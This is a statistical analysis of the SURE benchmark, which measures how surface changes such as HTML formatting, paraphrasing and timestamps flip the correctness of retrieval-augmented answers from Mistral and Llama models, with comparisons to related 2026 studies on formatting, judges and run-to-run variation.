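The effect of HTML on Mistral is a good example. For known questions with golden documents, the accuracy with the original passages was 70.81 percent, the lose rate 9.30 percent and the win rate 3.67 percent. The new accuracy is 70.81 − 9.30 + 3.67 = 65.18 percent, and the robustness rate is 100 − 9.30 − 3.67 = 87.03 percent. There are 11,037 such pairs, so the published percentages are enough to reconstruct the counts:

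| | Right with HTML | Wrong with HTML | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 6,789 | 1,026 (losses) | 7,815 |
| Wrong before | 405 (wins) | 2,817 | 3,222 |
| Total | 7,194 | 3,843 | 11,037 |

Accuracy fell by 5.63 points, but 12.97 percent of the answers changed in correctness. The net drop in accuracy reflects less than half of these changes, because each answer that became correct offsets one that became incorrect.

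When wins and losses are equal, accuracy doesn't change. Mistral comes close to this with passages in the simple style. On known questions with golden documents, 7.33 percent of the pairs went from right to wrong and 7.67 percent from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by only about a third of a point even though 15 percent of the answers flipped. HTML flipped fewer answers but lowered accuracy far more.

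The measure that matters depends on the decision. A developer choosing one format for a whole corpus will care mainly about the net change, since 400 wins make up for 400 losses. But a user who gets a wrong answer because of a document's style isn't helped when another user gets a correct one. The robustness rate captures these individual changes, although improvements also lower it.

### Do the losses outweigh the wins?

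A small difference between losses and wins could be due to chance. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, is designed for paired results of this kind. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, apply it to a similar problem, which is to find out whether a compressed or accelerated version of a model gives worse answers than the original. The test statistic is

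χ² = (losses − wins)² / (losses + wins)

The formula omits pairs whose correctness did not change because they affect the level of accuracy but provide no evidence about whether the surface change helped or hurt. If the surface change had no net effect, each flip would be equally likely to be a loss or a win. The statistic is the square of the distance between the number of losses and half the number of flips, measured in standard deviations. It would exceed 3.84, or 1.96 squared, by chance about 5 percent of the time.

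Yang and colleagues report rates without such a test, but their published table contains enough information to calculate it. HTML caused 1,431 flips for Mistral on known questions with golden documents. An even split would be about 716 losses, with a standard deviation of about 19. The actual number was 1,026, more than 16 standard deviations higher, and the statistic is

χ² = (1,026 − 405)² / (1,026 + 405) ≈ 270

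The result is very different for a timestamp from before the end of the model's training knowledge. In the 11,104 pairs for known questions with golden documents, the lose rate was 2.62 percent and the win rate 2.48 percent, or 291 losses and 275 wins:

χ² = (291 − 275)² / (291 + 275) ≈ 0.45

This is far below 3.84. The timestamp changed whether 566 answers were correct, but there is no good evidence that it made Mistral less accurate.

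The pairing makes the test more sensitive. Kübler and colleagues explain that accuracies measured on the same questions are not independent, and that treating them as independent usually overstates the uncertainty of the difference. By their variance formula, the 5.63-point drop with HTML has a standard error of 0.34 points. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of passages would give 0.63 points.

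McNemar's test has several versions, including an exact one and one with a correction for small samples. The simple formula is a reasonable choice here because, according to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, it usually produces false positives at close to the intended rate, while the exact version is too cautious, with a rate barely above 3 percent even for 100 pairs.

McNemar's test can show that a surface change shifts accuracy in one direction, but it does not measure how sensitive the answers are to that change. The simple style had 569 losses and 596 wins, so its statistic is only about 0.6, even though that rewrite flipped about three times as large a share of answers as the timestamp did. Testing whether more answers flip than expected requires a different comparison, because some answers change even when the same model runs twice on the same input.

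In their published tables, Yang and colleagues mark a perturbation as beneficial whenever its win rate is higher than its lose rate. They mark the simple style as beneficial for Mistral on known questions because it has 27 more wins than losses out of 7,766 pairs, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

### Many passages, few questions

These calculations overstate statistical significance because McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. The 11,037 pairs in the HTML case come from at most 500 questions, an average of at least 22 pairs per question. If HTML makes a question harder for the reader to answer, the reader may fail on many of the passages for that question, and those failures are not separate evidence.

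Medical researchers have the same problem when one patient provides several results. In *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which compares answers from patients with answers from their relatives, each patient and relative answered several questions. The analysis therefore uses a version of the test that Durkalski and colleagues developed for clustered data:

χ² = [Σₖ (bₖ − cₖ) / nₖ]² / Σₖ [(bₖ − cₖ) / nₖ]²

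For SURE, k would stand for a question, nₖ for its number of pairs, and bₖ and cₖ for its losses and wins. Each question then contributes one number: its losses minus its wins, divided by its number of pairs. Suppose one question has 20 pairs, all of them losses, and no other question has any flips. The ordinary statistic is 20² / 20 = 20, which looks highly significant. The adjusted statistic is 1² / 1² = 1, which is appropriate because all the evidence comes from one question.

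The adjusted test requires results for each question, which the published tables do not give. If every known question had 22 pairs and the reader responded to all of them in the same way, the HTML statistic would fall by a factor of 22, from 270 to about 12, which is still well above the 5 percent threshold of 3.84. The correction would be larger if a few questions supplied most of the golden passages, but such perfect agreement within questions is unlikely, so the drop in accuracy with HTML is probably real. An unadjusted statistic of 5 or 10 would be much weaker evidence. In addition, 15 conditions, two readers and both known and unknown questions allow 60 tests on golden documents alone, and about three of them would pass the 5 percent threshold by chance even if no surface change affected accuracy.

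### Documents without the answer

The robustness rate is nearly uninformative for noise documents. A loss is only possible if the original answer was right, and a win only if the new one is. The lose rate therefore cannot exceed the old accuracy, and the win rate cannot exceed the new accuracy, which puts a floor under the robustness rate:

RR ≥ 1 − old accuracy − new accuracy

When the reader does not know the answer and the document does not contain it, both accuracies are close to zero, so the robustness rate has to be close to 100 percent. For Mistral with HTML, it was 99.01 percent.

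The robustness rate can also be misleading for known questions with noise documents. Mistral's rate with HTML was 92.36 percent, higher than the 87.03 percent for golden documents. But its accuracy with the original noise documents was only 10.98 percent, and its lose rate was 5.89 percent. Mistral therefore lost more than half of its correct answers when the noise documents were in HTML, compared with about 13 percent for golden documents.

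Even that is not clearly a fault. The reader's instruction was to reply "NO-RES" in such cases, so a correct answer from memory violated it. If HTML made the reader reply "NO-RES" instead, SURE would count each change as a loss, although the reader was now following its instruction. For these reasons, the results for golden documents are the ones to use, and Yang and colleagues also concentrate on them.

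Comparing the two answers with each other, as well as with the list of accepted answers, would reveal a change from one wrong answer to another. Kim and colleagues do this by comparing numbers directly and using a language model to judge whether two answers in words are equivalent. When two of them labelled 100 pairs by hand, each agreed with the model on 93 to 95 percent. The model's errors were mostly missed changes. In seven of the eight disagreements, it had judged answers equivalent that the humans considered different, such as "late 2023" and "September 12, 2023".

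Kim and colleagues kept only questions that the system consistently got wrong without documents and right with them. Every test therefore starts from a correct answer that depends on the documents, which makes a failure easier to interpret. However, their data cannot show a surface change turning a wrong answer into a right one, whereas SURE counts such wins separately.

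## What the controlled experiments found

Yang and colleagues ran the full SURE test on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With golden documents, 83 to 96 percent of answers stayed correct or stayed incorrect after a surface change, depending on the change. The table gives the robustness rate for each condition as a percentage.

| Type | Change | Mistral, known | Mistral, unknown | Llama, known | Llama, unknown |
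|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Simple | 85.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 82.9 |
| Style | Complex | 87.4 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 84.9 |
| Source | Rewritten by another model | 87.6 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 85.7 |
| Source | Rewritten by the reader | 87.1 | 86.8 | 85.0 | 86.4 |
| Logic | Reversed | 89.3 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 89.7 |
| Logic | Shuffled | 91.9 | 91.4 | 93.2 | 91.7 |
| Logic | Reordered by a model | 93.2 | 92.9 | 93.9 | 93.4 |
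| Format | JSON | 88.5 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 89.6 |
| Format | HTML | 87.0 | 87.4 | 84.5 | 86.8 |
| Format | YAML | 90.9 | 90.5 | 89.9 | 90.8 |
| Format | Markdown | 92.5 | 92.6 | 92.2 | 93.5 |
| Metadata | Earlier timestamp | 94.9 | 94.5 | 95.8 | 95.6 |
| Metadata | Later timestamp | 94.9 | 94.4 | 95.9 | 95.6 |
| Metadata | Wikipedia link | 92.3 | 93.0 | 93.5 | 92.5 |
| Metadata | Twitter link | 93.6 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 94.0 |

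Largely the same changes matter for both models. On known questions, the six least stable conditions are the same for both and rank in the same order, from simple style and HTML up to JSON. The rank correlation across all 15 conditions is 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of this similarity comes from the test itself, because both models read the same passages and mostly the same altered copies.

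In general, changes that alter more of the text flip more answers. The style and source rewrites, which replace much of the wording, flipped 12 to 17 percent of answers. Adding a one-line timestamp flipped 4 to 6 percent. Reversing the sentences had more effect than having a model reorder them, probably because the order a model picks as most logical is often close to the original. HTML is the exception, because it leaves every word of the passage in place but flipped 13 to 16 percent of answers, about as many as a paraphrase.

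Yang and colleagues describe the rates within each type as relatively similar and average them in their later tests. That is reasonable for most types but not for format. On known questions, Llama's rate was 84.5 percent with HTML and 92.2 percent with Markdown, a gap of nearly 8 points, while its averages for the five types differ by only about 10 points. The average for format leaves out most of what a developer choosing between HTML and Markdown would want to know.

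### The cost of HTML

HTML also reduced accuracy the most. On known questions with golden documents, Llama's accuracy fell by 8.16 points, from 63.91 to 55.75 percent, and Mistral's fell by 5.63 points. Llama gave wrong answers to almost a fifth of the questions it had answered correctly with the original passages. On unknown questions, accuracy fell by 5.4 points for Llama and 4.1 for Mistral.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. Llama's rates correspond to about 1,242 losses and 387 wins, which give a McNemar statistic of 449. Allowing for repeated questions, as with Mistral, reduces the statistic to about 20, still well above the threshold of 3.84.

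The other formats did less damage. On known questions, JSON lowered Mistral's accuracy by 4.5 points and Llama's by 2.3, while YAML lowered each model's by less than half a point. Markdown made little difference to Mistral and raised Llama's accuracy. Outside the format tests, no change lowered accuracy on known questions by more than one point. Rewriting a passage switched more answers between right and wrong than most formats did, but it corrected about as many answers as it made wrong, or more.

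Like Mistral's accuracies, Llama's suggest that Yang and colleagues added the metadata to passages already in HTML. Llama's accuracy was 55.77 percent before they added the metadata, almost the same as the 55.75 percent after they changed the passages to HTML.

If the inference is correct, the high rates for timestamps do not show that a page with metadata works as well as plain text. Llama's accuracy with HTML and an earlier timestamp was 55.80 percent, about 8 points lower than with the plain passages in the format test. Whether the date fell before or after the model's knowledge cutoff made almost no difference to stability.

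### Known and unknown questions

Robustness rates were similar for known and unknown questions, differing by at most 2.4 points in the same condition. Accuracy differed much more. With the original passages in the format test, Mistral answered 70.81 percent of known questions and 53.32 percent of unknown ones correctly, while Llama answered 63.91 and 49.35 percent. Yang and colleagues conclude that robustness to spurious features is independent of what the model already knows.

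That conclusion is too strong, because the robustness rate combines two differences that partly cancel out. One is how often a correct answer becomes wrong, which is the lose rate divided by the original accuracy. For Mistral with simple style, this gives

known questions: 7.33 / 73.02 = 10.0 percent

unknown questions: 7.87 / 56.31 = 14.0 percent

Correct answers were therefore more likely to become wrong when the model could not have given them from memory. This held in all 15 conditions for both models, although the gap was sometimes tiny. Simplifying the passage, however, corrected a larger share of Mistral's wrong answers to known questions (28 percent) than to unknown ones (21 percent).

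Knowing the answer may help a model recognize it in an awkward passage. Small models may also tend to know well-documented facts, which Wikipedia states more clearly. SURE cannot separate these explanations, but surface changes probably do more harm on the questions where retrieval is most needed.

### Larger models and web documents

Yang and colleagues next tested six larger models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3) on SIG_Wiki, a small set of pairs on which both original models had been unstable. They chart the results but give exact figures for only some of the models. When the document carried a Twitter link, GPT-4o had a robustness rate of 89 percent, or 11 flips among the 100 pairs in that condition, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 81 to 94 percent.

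The second test set, SIG_Trivial, uses different questions, documents and search software. Yang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions, and used Bing to find three web pages containing the answer to each. These pages were longer than the Wikipedia passages. For each kind of change, the researchers drew 100 pairs at random instead of selecting difficult ones. The table shows the average robustness rates they report for the two sets, in percent.

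| Model and test set | Style | Source | Logic | Format | Metadata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, SIG_Wiki | 78.5 | 76.0 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, SIG_Wiki | 96.5 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 94.0 | 96.5 |
| Mistral-7B, SIG_Trivial | 88.0 | 94.0 | 94.5 | 94.0 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SIG_Trivial | 87.5 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 90.8 | 97.0 |

Yang and colleagues take the SIG_Wiki results as evidence that spurious features are a widespread problem across model families, sizes and architectures. The results show that larger models are not immune. But DeepSeek-V3 was stable on about 95 percent of pairs chosen because two other models were unstable on them, so it did not share most of the small models' difficulties. Qwen2.5-72B was much less stable on rewritten passages.

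General ability does not seem to predict the ranking. In the 2025 version of the paper, Yang and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini did best of the six models and beat the larger GPT-4o by a wide margin on format and metadata.

The effect of size is clearer within one model family. Yang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Robustness generally rose with size, but the 72-billion model was less robust than the 32-billion one to style, source and logic, though not to format or metadata. Robustness to metadata was high at every size.

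This trend is hard to interpret without the models' accuracies. A model that gets both versions of a question wrong counts as robust, so the 0.5-billion model's good result on metadata may partly reflect questions it got wrong both times. The drop at 72 billion parameters also comes from comparing only two models. It shows that a bigger model can be less robust than a smaller one in the same family, but not that robustness generally declines above 32 billion parameters.

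On SIG_Trivial, the small models' rates ranged from 87.5 to 99 percent. Each model's average was higher than its average on known questions in the full Wikipedia set, and the gains were largest for source rewrites. Longer web pages may state the answer more than once, which would give the model another chance to find it after a change. The questions may also have been easier. The flips therefore also occur outside Wikipedia passages, but they may be somewhat rarer on ordinary web pages.

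### Newer models

The final paper appeared in July 2026, but all the models in these tests date from 2024. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of SURE on 2026 models. Several 2026 studies vary the form or arrangement of source material, and some include newer models.

In *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) kept the search results for 2,391 questions fixed and compared the original Wikipedia pages with 13 altered versions. Each prompt contained five pages, at least one of which held the answer. They tested four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, including the recent Qwen 3.5 9B and the older Llama 3.1 8B.

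Paraphrasing every paragraph barely changed average accuracy for Qwen, Gemma 3 12B and Llama. The effect ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.1, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Even when a program deleted about half the text and left it incoherent, these three models' accuracy fell by only 2 to 4 points. Cutting each page to a short extract lowered their accuracy by more than 20 points, because only 53 percent of the extracts still contained the answer. Ross and colleagues conclude that the most important factor is whether the text still contains the answer. The fourth model, Mistral Nemo 12B, did not fit this pattern and improved with several of the shortened versions.

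These results look more reassuring than SURE's partly because Ross and colleagues report average accuracy, whereas SURE also counts flips, meaning answers that change from right to wrong or the reverse. Average accuracy also changed little when SURE paraphrased its passages. The figures from Ross and colleagues imply a substantial number of flips too. Gemma's accuracy fell from 80.6 to 79.4 percent with one set of paraphrases, a net loss of about 29 answers. McNemar's test found no significant difference, so 29² divided by the number of flips must be below 3.84. That requires at least about 219 flips, or 9 percent of the questions. Rounding in the published percentages could lower this minimum to around 7 percent. Either minimum is compatible with the 12 to 15 percent that flipped when SURE paraphrased its golden documents.

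*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) provides some evidence on how format affects more capable models. McMillan tested 11 models from 2025 on writing database queries. The models had to consult a description of the database in YAML, Markdown, JSON or a compact format called TOON. Average accuracy ranged from 72.3 to 75.4 percent across the four formats, and the difference was not significant.

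Individual models varied more. The gap between the best and worst format was 1.6 to 5.4 points for five of the six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, 12.2 points for the sixth, Claude Haiku 4.5, and 9.8 to 20.1 points for the five open models. The small gaps are weak evidence of sensitivity. McMillan ran roughly 100 queries for each combination of model, format and method of supplying the description, so chance alone could easily separate the best and worst of four formats by 5 points. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap in Llama 4 Maverick's scores, which were 71 percent with Markdown and 51 percent with JSON.

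Eliav tested even newer models on long contexts. With 512,000 tokens of context, Claude Sonnet 5 recalled 87 percent of the facts from plain text but only 67 percent from Markdown. Three quarters of its errors with Markdown were refusals citing insufficient information. SURE would count such a refusal as a loss, just like a wrong number, although a refusal is less likely to mislead a user. These percentages are based on only 20 questions, each asked three times.

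Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested current models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K3, in *RAG-Stress*. Their main experiment added explicit noise by editing passages to support a wrong answer. But they also varied whether the answer came near the beginning, middle or end of the passage, which is related to SURE's changes of sentence order.

The answer's position made little difference to average accuracy when the passages were unedited and the models were told to trust the documents. The seven models that Zhou and colleagues accessed through online services averaged 90.1 percent on TriviaQA questions with the answer near the beginning, 89.1 percent in the middle and 91.5 percent at the end. Position mattered more when the passage gave a false answer. On questions they had answered correctly without documents, these models adopted the false answer about 20 percent of the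 time when it was near the beginning or middle, and 25 percent when it was near the end. GPT-5.6 stayed at 20 to 21 percent in every position, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 19 percent at the beginning to 28 percent at the end.

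## Whether the measured sensitivity is real or produced by the test

A flip in SURE is a change in the grade a program gives a short answer. The grade depends on the document, but also on the scoring method, what the instruction allows and which tokens the model happens to generate. Any of the last three factors could make the model look more sensitive to surface form than it is.

### Scoring

A rigid scoring rule can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. If a new prompt leads a model to write "fifty years" instead of "50 years", a program that compares words will give the answer a lower score. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that such errors explain much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies reported.

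One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that differed in wording and layout. On five of the benchmarks, it compared conventional scoring with a model judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which decided whether each answer matched the reference answer in meaning.

The scoring method mattered most on multiple-choice questions, where the conventional method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer options instead of having it write an answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the conventional method gave the open model Gemma-2 accuracies from 25 to 90 percent across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more consistent, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The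 judge also cut the standard deviation for the older Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 14.1 to 1.8 percentage points, so newer training does not explain the stability.

These results weaken some of the earlier evidence about prompts. Sclar and colleagues compared label probabilities in the case where colons made accuracy fall sharply, so a judge reading the model's written answers might have found a much smaller drop.

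SURE is less exposed to this problem because the reader writes an answer and a program searches it for an accepted string. Hua and colleagues found that a conventional program can be as stable as a judge if it recognizes different ways of writing the same answer. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, their program simplifies each expression and checks whether it is equivalent to the reference. The average correlation between templates was 0.96 with both the program and the judge. SURE's program only recognizes the variants on its list, but the answers are short and the filter ensures that every golden document contains an accepted string, so a reader that copies its answer from the document will usually be marked correct.

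Yang and colleagues also checked their string-matching scores by having Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judge each answer in SIG_Trivial, the set built from web pages, with step-by-step reasoning. None of the ten average robustness rates changed by more than 3.7 points. If string matching had produced many false flips, switching to the judge should have raised most of the rates, but it lowered eight, raised one and left one unchanged.

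The lower rates may partly reflect an inconsistent judge rather than real flips that string matching had missed. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. At temperature 0, the figure was 2.8 percent for one model and 7.9 percent for the other. Those were close comparisons between two good answers, and checking a short answer against a reference is much easier. Still, a judge that misjudged 1.5 percent of answers at random would add about 3 points of false flips, enough to account for most of the drop in SURE's rates.

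Hua and colleagues' human labels are better evidence that flips are real, because the labelers could recognize a correct answer however the model phrased it. Three students marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73 percent of the 300 questions, correctness was the same under every template. The share was 88 percent on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but 52 percent on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions.

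Hua and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that templates hardly matter. But for more than a quarter of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. Average accuracy was stable because gains on some questions offset losses on others, much as they did when SURE paraphrased its passages.

The 27 percent is not directly comparable with SURE's flip rates, because 12 templates give an answer many more chances to change than two versions of a document. Hua and colleagues also report Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, and it allows a fairer comparison. If p is the share of correct answers, the probability that correctness differs between two templates picked at random is

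(1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p)

The combined kappa was 0.81, and 2p(1 − p) is never more than 0.5, so the probability of disagreement is at most about 9 percent. Flip rates for golden documents in SURE ranged from 4 to 17 percent. The two studies therefore seem compatible, although SURE varied the document and the other study varied the prompt.

### The instruction

Yang and colleagues adapted SURE's instruction, with its five-token limit and "NO-RES" option, from *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024). That paper reported that adding random, irrelevant documents to a prompt improved accuracy by up to about 35 percent. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments and traced most of the benefit to the instruction and the limit on output length.

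The replication used the same sources of questions and passages as SURE. Each prompt contained a golden passage and up to 18 passages drawn at random from the whole corpus, and the model could write at most 15 tokens. When the golden passage came last, just before the question, adding random passages raised accuracy, as in the original result. Llama-2-7B-Chat's accuracy rose from 56.5 percent with the golden passage alone to 58.7 percent with 14 random passages added. The accuracy of MPT-7B, another early open model, rose from 18.1 to 26.8 percent with six random passages. When the golden passage came first, 14 random passages lowered Llama-2's accuracy to 35.5 percent.

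Three newer models, Mistral-7B, Falcon3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did best without any random passages. Llama-3-8B seemed to benefit from them, with accuracy rising from 14.6 percent with the golden passage alone to 68.7 percent with 12 random ones added. Mazuryk and colleagues found that 73.6 percent of its outputs with the golden passage alone contained placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by a note to extract at most five tokens. Of the outputs with placeholders, 98.5 percent were wrong. For example, when asked how many inmates were on death row in the United States, Llama-3 wrote a blank to be filled in and the words "Please extract", although the passage gave the number as 2,718.

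Llama-3 apparently continued the instruction as if it were a form. Random passages made this less common, so they appeared to help the model find the answer.

Mazuryk and colleagues then changed the set-up one step at a time, and each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. The table shows accuracy in percent with the golden passage alone and with 14 random passages added.

| Set-up | Llama-2, golden only | Llama-2, with random | Llama-3, golden only | Llama-3, with random |
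|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction, 15 tokens | 60.9 | 61.0 | 14.6 | 67.9 |
| Chat template added | 9.1 | 22.9 | 67.5 | 35.2 |
| Limit raised to 100 tokens | 54.7 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| Plainer instruction | 81.3 | 78.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |

A chat template wraps the prompt in the markers that a chat model was trained with. With the template, Llama-3 wrote sentences instead of placeholders, but many replies began with words like "The answer can be found in Document" and reached the 15-token limit before giving the answer. These cut-off replies were more common with random passages, so the passages now seemed to hurt performance.

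A limit of 100 tokens fixed most of this. But with the golden passage alone, about half of Llama-2's wrong outputs still contained "NO-RES". In one example, the question was who the yellow rose of Texas was named after. The passage named Emily D. West, "also known as Emily Morgan", and the model replied "Emily Morgan" followed by "NO-RES". The scoring program marked this wrong because the reference answer was "Emily D. West".

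The plainer instruction dropped the five-token limit and the "NO-RES" option. All five models then scored between 81 and 87 percent with the golden passage alone, and adding 14 random passages slightly lowered every score. But with another instruction, which let the model reply that it was unsure, Qwen2.5 still gained about 2 points from the random passages.

SURE could still have a similar artifact, even though Yang and colleagues used the same instruction for both versions of each document. Mazuryk and colleagues also kept the instruction the same with and without random passages, and it hurt performance much more in one condition than in the other. HTML could likewise make a reader model more likely to reply "NO-RES", even when the model could still find the answer.

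The published figures suggest this happens. When the reader model answers correctly with a noise document, the answer usually comes from its memory, against the instruction, so the share of such answers roughly measures how readily the model answers anyway. The table shows Llama's accuracy on known questions, in percent.

| Form of the document | Noise documents | Golden documents |
|---|---|---|
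| HTML | 1.6 | 55.8 |
| JSON | 3.2 | 61.6 |
| Original text | 3.9 | 63.9 |
| YAML | 3.9 | 63.5 |
| Markdown | 5.8 | 67.0 |

The two columns rise almost together, and Mistral's figures follow a similar pattern. If HTML only made the answer harder to find in a document, it should have little effect on answers from memory. Refusals therefore probably account for some of the loss with HTML, but measuring how much would require the readers' outputs.

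A refusal is still a failure when the document contains the answer, so the effect is real for a system that uses this instruction. It may be much smaller with a different instruction. But the instruction cannot explain all sensitivity to format, because Llama 4 Maverick's large gap between JSON and Markdown appeared in McMillan's very different task of writing database queries. Rerunning SURE with the plainer instruction would show how much of its result depends on the wording.

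### Chance

Yang and colleagues report no second run on unchanged documents. Without one, it is hard to know how many answers would have changed anyway.

SURE's low temperature of 0.1 prevents most random changes in answers, but not when two answers are almost equally likely. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, which is ten here, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the model can answer only "49" or "59", each a single token, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The ratio between them is 1.5, and 1.5¹⁰ is about 58, so the model answers 49 about 98 percent of the time. If the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, the ratio rises to only about 2.2, and the model answers 49 about 69 percent of the time. Two runs of the same prompt would then differ in correctness about 43 percent of the time (2 × 0.69 × 0.31).

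Repeat runs would make it possible to separate this variation from the effect of a surface change. Let p be the probability of a correct answer with the original document and p′ the probability with the altered one. If the two runs are independent, the probability of a flip is

p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p) = [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] + (p − p′)²

The bracketed part is the average flip rate from running each version twice and comparing the two runs. The last term is what the surface change adds. If p and p′ are both 0.69, the change has no effect on accuracy, but SURE would still record a flip 43 percent of the time. A full baseline needs repeats of both versions, because altering a document can turn a question the model almost always answers correctly into one it answers correctly only about half the time.

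*JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how model judges respond to reworded prompts, repeats the unchanged prompt to get a baseline for how well a judge agrees with itself. It then measures how much further agreement falls when the wording changes. Paraphrasing reduced agreement by more than random variation could explain. SURE's flip rates are not corrected for random variation, so it adds to them.

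A small model's answers can vary a lot by chance between runs of the same prompt, even when its average accuracy barely changes. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on only 79 percent of the questions, yet the standard deviation of its overall accuracy between runs was just 0.2 percentage points.

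These results also imply a minimum rate of disagreement between two runs. On the other 21 percent of questions, no answer appeared more than eight times in ten runs, so at least 16 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagreed. Across all the questions, two runs therefore gave different answers at least 7 percent of the time (0.21 × 16/45). Random variation should cause fewer flips in SURE, because its temperature was lower and a change from one wrong answer to another doesn't count. But a rate of 7 percent would explain most of the metadata flips and about half of the paraphrasing flips. Random variation was much smaller for the three larger models that Pinhanez and colleagues tested, which were consistent on 96 to 99 percent of questions at the same temperature.

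Hardware also adds some variation. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that using a different graphics processor or processing a different number of prompts together can slightly change token probabilities. Above temperature 0, these changes can significantly affect the text. Short answers, such as those in SURE, are less vulnerable because they contain fewer tokens.

*Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) compared repeated prompts with reworded ones at temperature 0. For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of distinct outputs divided by the number of runs was 0.09 when the prompt was repeated exactly and 0.27 when it was reworded. This suggests that wording has an effect beyond random variation. It is weak evidence about correctness, however, because any difference in the text counted as a distinct output. The paper also describes the model inconsistently,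 so it is unclear which version produced the figures.

SURE's results limit how much of the measured sensitivity chance can explain. Random variation should be roughly similar for all the perturbations, since the readers and the temperature were the same. Even if chance caused every flip that followed an added timestamp, it would explain only about a third of Mistral's flips with the simple style, and a quarter of Llama's. Chance also can't explain the drop in accuracy with HTML, where losses far outnumbered wins.

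The timestamp flips look very much like chance. For Llama, the earlier timestamp had a lose rate of 2.08 percent and a win rate of 2.11 percent. A repeat run without any timestamp could easily give similar figures.

### Selected pairs

Yang and colleagues built SIG_Wiki by drawing 100 pairs for each perturbation from the golden-document pairs on which both Mistral and Llama had flipped. Because these are hard cases, a robustness rate on this set does not estimate how often answers change in ordinary use. For example, GPT-4o's flip rate with a Twitter link could be much lower across all documents than in SIG_Wiki.

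Selection also makes a retest informative, because pairs that flipped only by chance should often be stable the second time, while pairs with a real effect should mostly flip again. Yang and colleagues report Llama's rates on SIG_Wiki as the baseline for a training experiment. The table compares these rates, in percent, with Llama's average rates on known questions in the full Wikipedia set.

| Test set | Style | Source | Logic | Format | Metadata |
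|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set, known questions | 84.3 | 85.7 | 92.6 | 88.7 | 94.8 |
| SIG_Wiki | 10.0 | 15.5 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 94.0 |

If every original flip had recurred, all the rates on SIG_Wiki would be zero. For style, source, logic and format, between 76 and 90 percent of the pairs flipped again. If a surface change had no effect, p would equal p′ and the probability of a flip would be 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50 percent. Most of the selected flips of these four types must therefore reflect real effects. The share of real effects among all flips is probably lower, because selecting pairs that flipped in both models favours strong, repeatable effects.

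For metadata, by contrast, Llama was stable on 94 percent of the pairs, even though Yang and colleagues had supposedly chosen those pairs because it was unstable on them. They do not explain this figure.

Many of the original metadata flips may have been random. This fits the nearly equal wins and losses for timestamps, but it is hard to reconcile with a robustness rate as high as 94 percent. Random flips tend to be concentrated in questions the model could easily answer either way, and those questions should often flip again. Suppose a tenth of the pairs flipped 40 percent of the time and the rest never did. The robustness rate would be 96 percent in the full set, but only about 60 percent in a retest of the pairs that had flipped. For the retest to reach 94 percent, the random flips would have to be spread thinly over nearly all the questions, which is unlikely at a temperature of 0.1.

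The metadata pairs may also not have met the selection rule. Llama's rate on them is almost the same as its rate in the full set, as expected if they were drawn without regard to earlier flips. There may have been too few unstable pairs to choose from. For the earlier timestamp, about 800 of the 15,359 golden-document pairs flipped for Mistral and about 660 for Llama. If these flips were independent, only about 34 pairs would have flipped for both models, and SIG_Wiki needed 100. The actual overlap could be larger, since some passages are probably hard for both models.

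A third explanation is that the retest did not start from the HTML pages that seem to have been the originals in the first metadata test, so the earlier flips might not recur.

Whichever explanation is right, SIG_Wiki provides little evidence that larger models handle metadata better. Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3 did barely better than the small Llama model on those pairs.

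## How document format affects answers: HTML, Markdown, JSON and plain text

In SURE's HTML condition, Yang and colleagues put seven tags around a 100-word passage. In *HtmlRAG*, Tan, Dou and colleagues (2024) found that real web pages averaged over 80,000 tokens, more than 90 percent of which were styling rules, scripts, comments and other tokens with no useful content. SURE's short template cannot show how a reader model handles a page of that size.

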